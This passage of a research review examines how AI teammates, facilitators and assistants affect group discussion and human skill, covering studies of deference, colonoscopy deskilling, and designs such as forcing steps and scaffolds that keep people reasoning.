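Nine of the ten groups finally chose the ranking that the AI had first proposed. This is weaker evidence of deference than it seems, because in eight groups at least one teacher had agreed with the AI from the start, giving its ranking two of the three votes. Still, the AI's agreement with one teacher seemed to put pressure on the other. In seven groups, only one teacher initially agreed with the AI, and in five of these the dissenter switched. Dissenters often credited their colleague's arguments, but one said she began to doubt herself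 only when she saw that the AI had reached the same ranking. Without the AI's vote, these seven pairs would have had to settle their differences by argument.

### Five weeks with the same AI

Newer systems can follow a discussion without a person controlling them. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that joined 17 student teams for about ten minutes of chat a week over five weeks. Software monitored each chat and prompted the AI to speak when, for example, the team agreed too quickly or someone fell silent. In nine teams, the AI challenged quick agreement and raised neglected perspectives. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to contribute and acknowledged overlooked points. Neither version was meant to give a verdict, unlike the AI in the teachers' groups.

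Students rated the supportive version less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader". Like the teachers, they seemed to want an AI that contributed to the substance of the discussion. They rated the AI higher in sessions where it wrote more, and their ratings did not depend on how much they had trusted AI before the study. They expressed agreement less often and used less social language when replying to the AI than when replying to each other.

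Even so, teams with the supportive version improved more over time. Their ratings of how well they combined ideas and dealt with disagreements started lower than the other teams' ratings but were higher by the last session analysed. The AI may gradually have drawn students into the discussion, or the students may have bonded over finding it irritating. Nixon and colleagues found that teams that considered the AI less helpful improved the most, which fits the second explanation. Every team had an AI, so the study cannot show whether either version was better than having none.

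### Whether the AI crowds out conversation

Nia Nixon and her colleagues reported a less encouraging result in July 2026, in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*. They randomly assigned students to either 16 teams of two people and an AI or 17 teams of three people. The consultant Scott Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, describes the task as an 18-minute text discussion of a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model with a fixed personality and the name Clever Lamarr.

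The researchers analysed the chats with measures from *Group Communication Analysis* (2018), including newness and communication density. Newness is the extent to which someone adds information instead of referring to what the group has already shared, and communication density is how concisely they convey information. The AI talked more than anyone else and stuck most closely to its own earlier points, but it scored lowest on both measures. Students with an AI teammate responded less to each other than students in all-human teams did, and they reported less status and a weaker sense of belonging. These effects appeared almost immediately.

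As Graffius points out, the teams with an AI also had one person fewer, which could explain part of the result. A student in an all-human team had two people to respond to, while a student in an AI team had one person and the AI. If students divided their replies equally between teammates, only half of the replies in the AI teams would go to a person, even if the AI did nothing to discourage conversation. Having two human teammates instead of one might also give a student a stronger sense of belonging. The researchers calculated their measures per student, but this cannot show how the AI teams would have behaved with a third person.

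The study therefore tests what happens when an AI replaces a colleague, not when it joins a panel that keeps all three members. To separate the effect of adding an AI from the effect of losing a colleague, researchers would also need teams of two people without an AI and teams of three people with one.

Among the teams with an AI, students felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat. This finding avoids the problem of group size because it doesn't compare teams with and without an AI. But the researchers did not vary how much the AI talked, so it may have filled more of the chat because students already felt left out and said little. They also had no strong measure of decision quality, so the study doesn't show whether the less responsive teams made worse decisions.

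### Groups with several AIs

Groups may also include more than one AI. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, members worked in random pairs. Both members of a pair separately described the same abstract shape in one sentence, then saw each other's description. They earned more the closer the two descriptions were in meaning. Participants knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs there were. The experiments involved 127 people, 79 of them in the main comparison. The table shows the average similarity of the final descriptions in each group, where 1 would mean identical.

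| Share of AI agents | People in the group | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

The groups with the smallest and largest shares of AI reached similar levels of agreement, but on different kinds of description. The group with three AIs settled on descriptions of something recognisable, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". The group with 18 AIs settled on lists of shapes such as triangles and squares, and its six people were less satisfied with the final description.

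The pattern across the five shares is much less certain, because Chen and colleagues tested only one group at each share. Members influenced each other, so another group with the same share could have settled on something quite different. The choice of model also mattered. When they used a weaker model for a third of the members, similarity was 0.73 instead of 0.53. The game also paid people to match their partners, so they had good reason to adopt the majority's wording even if they disliked it, and less reason than a grant panel to hold out for a better answer.

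### When each member knows something different

Discussion matters most when no member has enough information to find the best option alone. Suppose the panel must choose between a library and a clinic. All three members know of two strengths of the library. The clinic has three, but each member knows of a different one, learned from a different referee. Each member therefore counts two strengths for the library and only one for the clinic. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. If the members begin by comparing preferences, they will all choose the library and see little reason to continue. Groups in experiments on hidden profiles also tend to spend more time on information everyone has than on information only one member has.

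An AI could help by asking each member what her referee said. But if it has seen only the file that all three members share, its summary will list the library's two strengths and none of the clinic's. The members may then think they have covered everything and stop talking. If they give the AI all their notes in advance, it can list the clinic's three strengths, and the panel can choose correctly even though the AI has replaced the discussion.

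*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with 81 teams, some of which worked with an AI based on ChatGPT. Teams whose AI had centralised knowledge of the case made more accurate decisions than teams without an AI. When the AI's knowledge was as uneven as the people's, teams did no better than those without an AI. These teams' discussions were only moderately less biased, and they mistrusted the AI and made poor use of its information.

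The well-informed AI's success mainly supports the idea that an AI can replace some discussion, because it supplied facts that members would otherwise have had to get from each other. The discussion may also have improved, since Zercher and colleagues found less of the usual bias towards shared information and initial preferences in these teams. However, a real panel's AI would often resemble the less successful one, because it would lack information that only one member had, such as what a referee had said by phone.

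Experiments with an AI facilitator that knows none of the facts are a better test of whether an AI can draw out what people know. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five people chose a city for a sporting event. Members had different facts about three cities, and each member's facts alone favoured the same second-best city. Some groups had no help, some saw a message encouraging everyone to share what they knew, and others had a human or AI facilitator. The AI, GPT-4o, sent a message every 90 seconds and often addressed quiet members by name.

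| Help | All five members added a new fact | Facts mentioned favoured the best city | Group chose the best city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, but they did not choose the best city significantly more often. In at least 40% of the groups with the AI, the facts members had mentioned favoured the best city, but the group still chose another. Groups' choices were more closely linked to facts about the city that everyone had initially preferred than to facts about the other cities. Choosing a city other than the best one may sometimes have been reasonable, because Alsobay and colleagues identified the best city by giving every positive or negative fact the same weight, and a group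 might care more about transport than weather.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI facilitator could also improve the decision. In the experiment, 138 groups of three strangers chose the best of three job candidates. For each candidate, each member saw four ratings that the whole group shared and two that nobody else had. An AI based on GPT-5 followed the chat without seeing the ratings. When intervening seemed useful, it summarised the discussion, prompted a quiet member or argued for an alternative to the emerging favourite. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others each member had a private facilitator. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without an AI, compared with 26 of 46 in each of the two AI conditions.

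The public facilitator brought out more of what individual members knew. Groups that had one mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six private ratings for the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without an AI. With private facilitators, the average was 1.9, not significantly higher than without an AI, but decisions improved just as much. Drawing out private information therefore cannot fully explain the improvement. Groups with either kind of facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, and Córdova and colleagues counted a decision as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate. In some groups, the AI may have helped a third member agree with two who were already right, without bringing out any new facts.

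Members' starting positions may explain why only one of these facilitators improved decisions. Everyone in the city task began with the same wrong favourite, whereas each member's information in the hiring task pointed to a different candidate, giving the group an obvious disagreement to resolve. Córdova and colleagues also told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, which made the facts easier to combine once someone had mentioned them. They also used a newer model, which intervened when help seemed necessary instead of at fixed intervals. If the starting positions explain the difference, a facilitator would help a panel least when all its members favour the same project from the start.

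Neither facilitator seemed to make people talk less. Both experiments had the same number of decision-makers with and without an AI, and people sent similar numbers of messages either way. They also rated their groups' discussions about equally well. These results make it less likely that adding any AI to a group chat damages relations between people, although a facilitator has a more limited role than the talkative teammate in the July study.

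Some organisations may prefer to use an AI instead of a second person. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it on product development tasks. This suggests that an AI can replace some of what a colleague contributes to such tasks. But if only one panel member knows that a hospital has promised to fund the clinic, an AI working with another member cannot supply that fact, so someone has to ask her or she has to mention it.

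## Whether people reason worse once the AI is taken away

If the foundation lost access to its AI halfway through a funding round, the panel would have to judge the last twenty applications alone. Its members might do worse than people who had never used an AI, for reasons that are easy to confuse. A member may give up sooner because reading a file herself now feels slow. A newcomer may never have learned to judge a research plan, because the AI judged every plan she saw. A veteran may have lost an ability she once had.

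These possibilities require different evidence. If people give up sooner, the effect would appear within minutes and might be gone by the next morning. To show that the newcomer failed to learn, researchers need a comparison with similar people who practised without AI. To show that the veteran lost a skill, they need a record of how well she did before the AI arrived.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first two, people worked on fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the AI was removed and everyone worked on the same three problems alone. In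 the third trial, people answered five questions about pairs of short texts, with or without AI, and then three more without it. Each session lasted about 15 minutes. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

The table shows how they did on the last three problems.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, had AI earlier | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, had AI earlier | Skipped, never had AI |
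|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Skipped problems count as unsolved, but skipping doesn't account for the whole gap. Of the problems they attempted, people who had lost the AI solved 71%, 79% and 83% in the three trials, compared with 83%, 83% and 90% for the others.

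The first trial exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could solve three without understanding fractions. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the AI, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In the second trial, Liu and colleagues instead based exclusions on a short test that everyone took first, without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The reading trial, which also began with an unaided question, found clear differences on both measures, though in a much smaller group.

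In the second trial, people also reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the group that never had AI. This doesn't show that asking for hints is harmless, because people chose how to use the AI and may have differed to begin with. People who had the AI but ignored it solved 89%, 12 points more than the group without AI, though neither group used it. Those who ignored it must therefore have differed in some way that the three easy opening problems didn't reveal, and those who asked for answers may have differed too. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar association from two more controlled studies, in which users who kept thinking while the AI helped them did better alone afterwards. It also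 doesn't claim that the thinking caused the better performance.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. The first is that after a run of instant answers, people may expect problems to take seconds, so working one out feels like more effort than before. This is a contrast effect, and because their pay was flat, people had little reason to resist it. The second reason is that people may not have learned what they can do alone. Students interviewed for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), a study of introductory programming, described something similar over a longer period. Some said their confidence dropped substantially without AI, though others were unaffected or even felt more confident because they had noticed the AI's limits.

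Lack of practice could also explain part of the result. The group without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems and had seen the correct solution whenever they got one wrong. One of the three final problems repeated one of these. This practice may have made them better at fractions by the end, even if the AI harmed no one. Practice is a less convincing explanation of the reading results, since answering five questions about esports or asteroids probably helps little with the next three.

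In the second trial, people without AI had a sidebar of worked examples, which also disappeared before the final problems. This controlled for the change in the screen, but losing a few examples is much less disappointing than losing an assistant that solves everything. A better test of whether this contrast explains the effect would take away a calculator or a helpful person, or give people a break before the final problems. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. The flyingpenguin blog post *Skinner's AI* objects that they measured how fast dependence sets in under engineered conditions rather than the effects of ordinary use. This is a fair objection to any claim of lasting harm, but it is less persuasive about the AI itself, because ordinary chatbots also give complete answers to fraction problems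 in seconds.

### Failing to learn a skill

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write all the code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on the library, without AI. The group that had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper gives this as a 17% difference, but it is closer to 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing requests. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

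The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them, so we would expect practice to help most with this skill. Programmers also need it to check an AI's code.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
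|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

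People who asked for explanations learned far more than those who asked only for working code. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already finds the library hard may keep asking the AI to fix her code. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the random assignment identifies the average effect of having the AI, while the comparison between ways of using it is only descriptive.

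*Faster Completion, Less Learning* examined this on a larger scale, using records from ALEKS, the mathematics program behind the 3.2 million interactions mentioned earlier. The researchers compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require reading a plot and moving things on the screen. If students had simply become quicker or lazier, they should have spent less time on both. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% in college, 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school. There was no detectable change among fifth-graders, who are about ten and have less freedom to use AI unsupervised.

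The researchers used a placement test from more than 400 American colleges to check whether students also learned less. They analysed only questions that the software assigned at random, because it normally picks questions to suit each student. Across 6,698 answers from supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would lower a 60% chance of a correct answer to about 53%. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a fall in the odds of between 2% and 44%.

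In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. The researchers consider the contrast with supervised tests their best evidence that AI was responsible, because a new curriculum or a weaker generation of students should move scores in the same direction in both. Response times also fit this explanation. They fell on word problems in unsupervised tests but not in supervised ones, so students had not become generally faster at them.

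The contrast is good evidence that students use AI during unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence that AI caused the lower supervised scores, because the two changes could have different causes. For example, a decline in students' reading could have lowered their supervised scores on word problems while AI raised their unsupervised scores. That decline would have to have begun around ChatGPT's release, since the supervised results showed no such trend in the two years before. The researchers also never observed anyone using AI, and the study times and test scores come from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

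A randomised experiment makes their explanation more plausible. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 high-school students and gave some of them GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48% better in practice than students without GPT-4, but 17% worse in a later exam where no one could use it.

Other results are less discouraging. In a university course on mathematical proofs, students who got access to an AI earlier earned higher homework scores, but *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports no significant difference in an exam without it. The higher homework scores were therefore a poor sign of better reasoning, but the study detected no harm either. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainee doctors who learned with an AI that points out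 growths in the bowel scored better on quality measures in later examinations, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. An AI that points something out while trainees are looking may still teach them to see it, whereas giving students a finished solution to a fraction problem leaves them nothing to work out.

### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence that people can lose a skill they already had also comes from bowel examinations. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such an AI in late 2021. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it.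 The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it (145 of 648). After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period.

The doctors were not randomly assigned to use the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics filled the gap from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tired or hurried doctors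 might find fewer growths. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as chance alone would tend to produce if those clinics had just had an unusually good season.

Two other figures from the study complicate the idea of lost skill. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. This difference could be due to chance, but it may be a sign that something besides the absence of AI had changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that trials have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already slipped. The average number of advanced adenomas found per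 examination also hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors mainly missed less serious growths.

The team called for randomised trials and later described its own work as hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, still found direct evidence of deskilling in medicine only in this study.

Later studies of colonoscopy have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI, while they used one, and after they lost it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is a cruder measure than how often they found adenomas, because it relies on the doctor's estimate of size.

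| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the data fit a lasting fall in the odds of up to 24%, but don't fit well with one as large as the Polish one. They also did no better with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had little to lose. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last period, and ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss.

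Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm might fade once the AI is gone. A study in Japan by Okumura and colleagues makes this explanation less likely. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, doctors there used AI for some patients over three years, and their detection rates without it did not fall. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study covered a single hospital, and the research team included people who had developed the AI.

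Together, these studies make a rapid, general loss of skill among experienced doctors look unlikely. They don't rule out a slower loss, or one that affects only doctors who rely heavily on the AI.

### From fractions and polyps to grant applications

Most of these experiments tested something close to full delegation. In the fraction trials, the AI gave people finished answers, and the programmers could have their AI write all the code. A grant panel that asks an AI for summaries, a ranking and a second opinion still has to choose, so its members keep practising at least how to make the choice.

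The colonoscopy AI is a closer match for a ranking, because it directs the doctor's attention to certain spots and leaves her to judge them, much as a ranking directs the panel to certain files. If any skill fades, we would expect searching to fade more than judging. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they had such a system. A panel that reads only the top ten would stay in practice at comparing strong applications but would rarely search a clumsy one for a good idea. In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may redirect the attention they save, for example to exposing hidden parts of the bowel, which they call skill reallocation. The Polish study did not record whether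 this happened.

None of the trials tested summaries. The reading trial is the closest, but its AI answered questions about one-paragraph texts instead of summarizing them. Someone who works from summaries for years might become slower at finding the weak step in a twenty-page plan, though this is a guess by analogy.

Confirmation requests should harm people's reasoning least, because the person forms a judgment first, but there are reasons for caution. The four programmers who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code learned least. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on mammograms in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. A panel member who knows that the AI will check her choice may likewise read less carefully before making it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study lasting several weeks in which AI help improved people's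 accuracy while they had it. Their accuracy before the help in each session did not detectably improve over the weeks, and their accuracy on new items immediately afterwards declined from week to week. A drop straight after use looks more like reduced effort than a lost skill.

### When a lost skill matters

A defender of division of labour can reply that a lost skill matters only if the AI can be absent or wrong. In the following invented example, the AI's errors matter more than its absences. Suppose the AI is available for 98 of every 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right on 90% of them. A panel member is right 70% of the time alone. She corrects 40% of the AI's mistakes and never overrules it when it is right. After years of relying on it, she is right only 60% of the time alone and corrects only 20% of its mistakes. On the two decisions without AI, she now gets 0.2 fewer right on average.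 On the other 98, the AI makes about ten mistakes, and she corrects two of them instead of four. She therefore loses about ten times as many correct decisions from catching fewer errors as from deciding less well alone. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the two losses would be about equal and both very small.

The defence therefore gets stronger as AI improves, provided the AI's remaining errors are ordinary ones. Allan Tucker, another professor quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, argues that doctors' skills still matter even if more cancer is found, because a biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

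The Japanese data may include cancers that doctors missed while using AI. In a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), two doctors point out that the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the group examined without AI. They suggest that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The patients were matched, not randomised, so those examined without AI may have been at higher risk in ways the matching did not account for. If the letter is right, though, doctors need their own searching skills even while using AI, and a detection rate that counts small growths would not reveal the missed cancers.

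The defence also assumes that people already have the skill and need it only for the task in hand. Liu and colleagues point out that a child who cannot do fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a calculator is always available.

### What a long-term trial would need

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but not at the scale on which they now use AI. Companies' usage records cover that scale but don't show what anyone learned. A trial could partly fill this gap by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI for many months. It would include beginners, to see whether they learn, and experienced people, to see whether they get worse.

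Everyone would take a test before starting to use the AI, and later tests at different delays after it is taken away. A drop that appears an hour after people lose the AI and is gone a week later probably reflects effort or contrast. Paying some participants for right answers would help confirm this, because money can restore effort but not missing knowledge. If a drop persists but disappears after a few practice cases, the person was out of practice and had not lost the skill entirely. Some tests should also include AI answers with planted errors, since catching those is the skill that matters most in the calculation above.

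Budzyń and colleagues call for crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. These are efficient for temporary effects. They are less suitable for lasting ones, because someone who lost a skill in the first half would carry the loss into the second. Separate groups would be safer, but they need more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the gap in Liu and colleagues' second trial, each group would need:

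2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392 people

If a third of participants dropped out, the trial would have to start with almost 590 in each group. Testing summaries, rankings and confirmation separately against no AI would take four groups, or about 2,350 people.

Keeping the comparison group away from AI would also be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and about a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. The researchers solved the problem by recording screens during a session of about an hour, which would be impossible over a year of ordinary work. Researchers would instead have to supervise the tests, compare people by the group they were assigned to, and track how much each person still did alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, separates how much people do alone from how often they ask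 the AI for help. If two panel members consulted the AI equally often, but one read the file first and the other didn't read it at all, a count of their requests would not show the difference.

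## Whether the exchange can be arranged so that people keep thinking

A panel member who reads a file before consulting the AI has her own opinion to compare with its answer. Software can require this order, or a panel can adopt it as a rule. Researchers have tested this and several other ways of keeping people involved, mostly on individuals doing short tasks.

### Deciding first, waiting or asking

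Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested forcing steps in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one also displayed a warning when the AI's confidence was low. The three forcing steps made people decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

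| Right ingredient chosen for removal | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing step removed the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those with an ordinary design. But they were still much less accurate on these meals than people without AI, and their accuracy over all the meals was no better than with the ordinary designs. This may be because the steps also led them to reject some good advice. When the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient on average about 67% of the time with a forcing step and 72% with the ordinary designs. Results for the three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

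People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from the forcing steps. On meals where the AI was wrong, the share of their answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But this first group also trusted and liked the forcing steps less than the ordinary designs, while the others rated the two about equally. Buçinca and colleagues feared that forcing steps could widen the gap between the two groups and that users would resist them. They suggested reserving the most effective steps for the few decisions they would improve most.

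Forcing steps don't always reduce deference. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. They failed most clearly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less. Pay and immediate feedback together worked better on Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but a grant panel doesn't get immediate feedback on whether it chose well.

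### Thinking before the AI writes

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested withholding a chatbot's drafting function until the user had done some thinking. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, had 398 people write an essay on the four-day working week from summaries of four sources. One group had no AI, and a second had a chatbot that would draft text from the start. A third began with a version of the chatbot designed to teach, and could switch to drafting only after writing down a position and a supporting argument. A fourth also began with the teaching version, but could switch after a delay copied from someone in the third group, regardless of what they had written. Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources, half of them flawed, without AI help.

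| | No AI | Drafting from the start | Drafting after a position and argument | Drafting after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of essay copied from the AI | n/a | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Prompts sent | n/a | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

People who had to state a position first kept much less of the AI's text than those who could ask for a draft immediately. The requirement may not be the reason, because people who only faced a delay kept just as little, and many of them had not used the delay to form a view. When drafting became available to 60 of them as they wrote, 38 had not yet written a position and an argument, including 16 whose page was still blank. The teaching version may explain more of the difference. It stayed on until people switched it off, and fewer than half of those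 in the third group who unlocked drafting ever asked for a draft.

The lock did not make people better at spotting flaws. Those who had to state a position and those who had drafting from the start both caught about 49% of the flawed passages. When they caught a flaw, the first group named its type correctly more often (90% compared with 78%). But they did not catch and correctly name a significantly larger share of all flawed passages (44% compared with 38%).

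Su and colleagues suggest that people who had to state a position judged the passages faster because they already understood the material. If so, people who wrote without AI should also have been fast, but they took 21 minutes. Tiredness is not a good explanation either, since people in the delay group had written for as long and took almost three minutes longer. That comparison is less reliable than the others, because the team recruited the delay group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and a timer fault kept drafting locked for 14 of its 94 members.

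The lock caused little resentment. People reported more effort with it than with drafting from the start (5.2 versus 4.5 out of 7), but not significantly more frustration or disruption, and total time on the two tasks was about the same. However, their essays contained fewer counter-arguments. A panel that commits to a view early might likewise search less for reasons against it.

Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested a more demanding kind of preparation. They had 297 US knowledge workers each write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half used a scaffold, a set of panels that appeared after their first request. In these panels, they specified the reader, the message and what they wanted the reader to do, then chose analyses, a structure and points to consider from options generated for their task. The AI wrote a draft only after they had made these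 choices. The others used an ordinary chat window, and everyone used one for the second brief.

An AI judge rated the briefs on seven qualities, each from 1 to 4. The scaffold group scored 0.09 points higher on the first brief and 0.07 higher on the second, or roughly 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations. Human raters, who scored a sample of 107 briefs, gave the group a larger advantage of about 0.44 points on both briefs. They saw the headings and lists in the briefs and the AI judge did not, so layout may account for some of the difference between the human and AI ratings. The AI judge found no reliable improvement in how clear the recommendations were or how well organised the briefs were.

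People spent 27.8 minutes on the first brief with the scaffold and 16.4 without it. On the second brief, both groups took just under 11 minutes. People who had used the scaffold gave the AI clearer goals and broke the task down more, and their prompts scored 14.4 out of 39, compared with 11.1 for the other group. But 37% of them simply pasted in the task's wording, as did 44% of the others.

Among people who returned three days later, 65% of scaffold users could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. For the second brief, the figures were 54% and 38%. These results fit the idea that planning makes people engage more. However, only 159 people returned, and Kewenig and colleagues counted an answer as correct even if it named the other brief's topic.

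The scaffold had less effect on how people described their own thinking. Their answers differed reliably on only one of 13 questions about planning and writing, which was about breaking the task into smaller steps. People also felt less in control with the scaffold. They reported a higher workload while using it (4.7 out of 10 compared with 4.0), but not on the second brief.

The experiment doesn't show whether the scaffold makes people more critical readers, because the team planted no errors in the AI's drafts. Clearer instructions help the AI write a better brief even if the user doesn't read it more carefully. A panel could use the same idea by agreeing on what makes an application fundable before asking the AI for a ranking. The members would have to decide what they value, and they would then have criteria for checking the ranking.

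### Giving a reason before accepting

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested whether students would accept fewer bad suggestions if they had to explain their decisions. Students on a data science course had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed an unsuitable structure. In the main comparison, 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another 64 also wrote a brief reason for each decision.

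Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among those who did not. Both groups accepted similar shares of the sound suggestions (86% with reasons and 81% without, a difference that could be chance). The students who gave reasons had therefore become better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones, not just more reluctant to accept advice.

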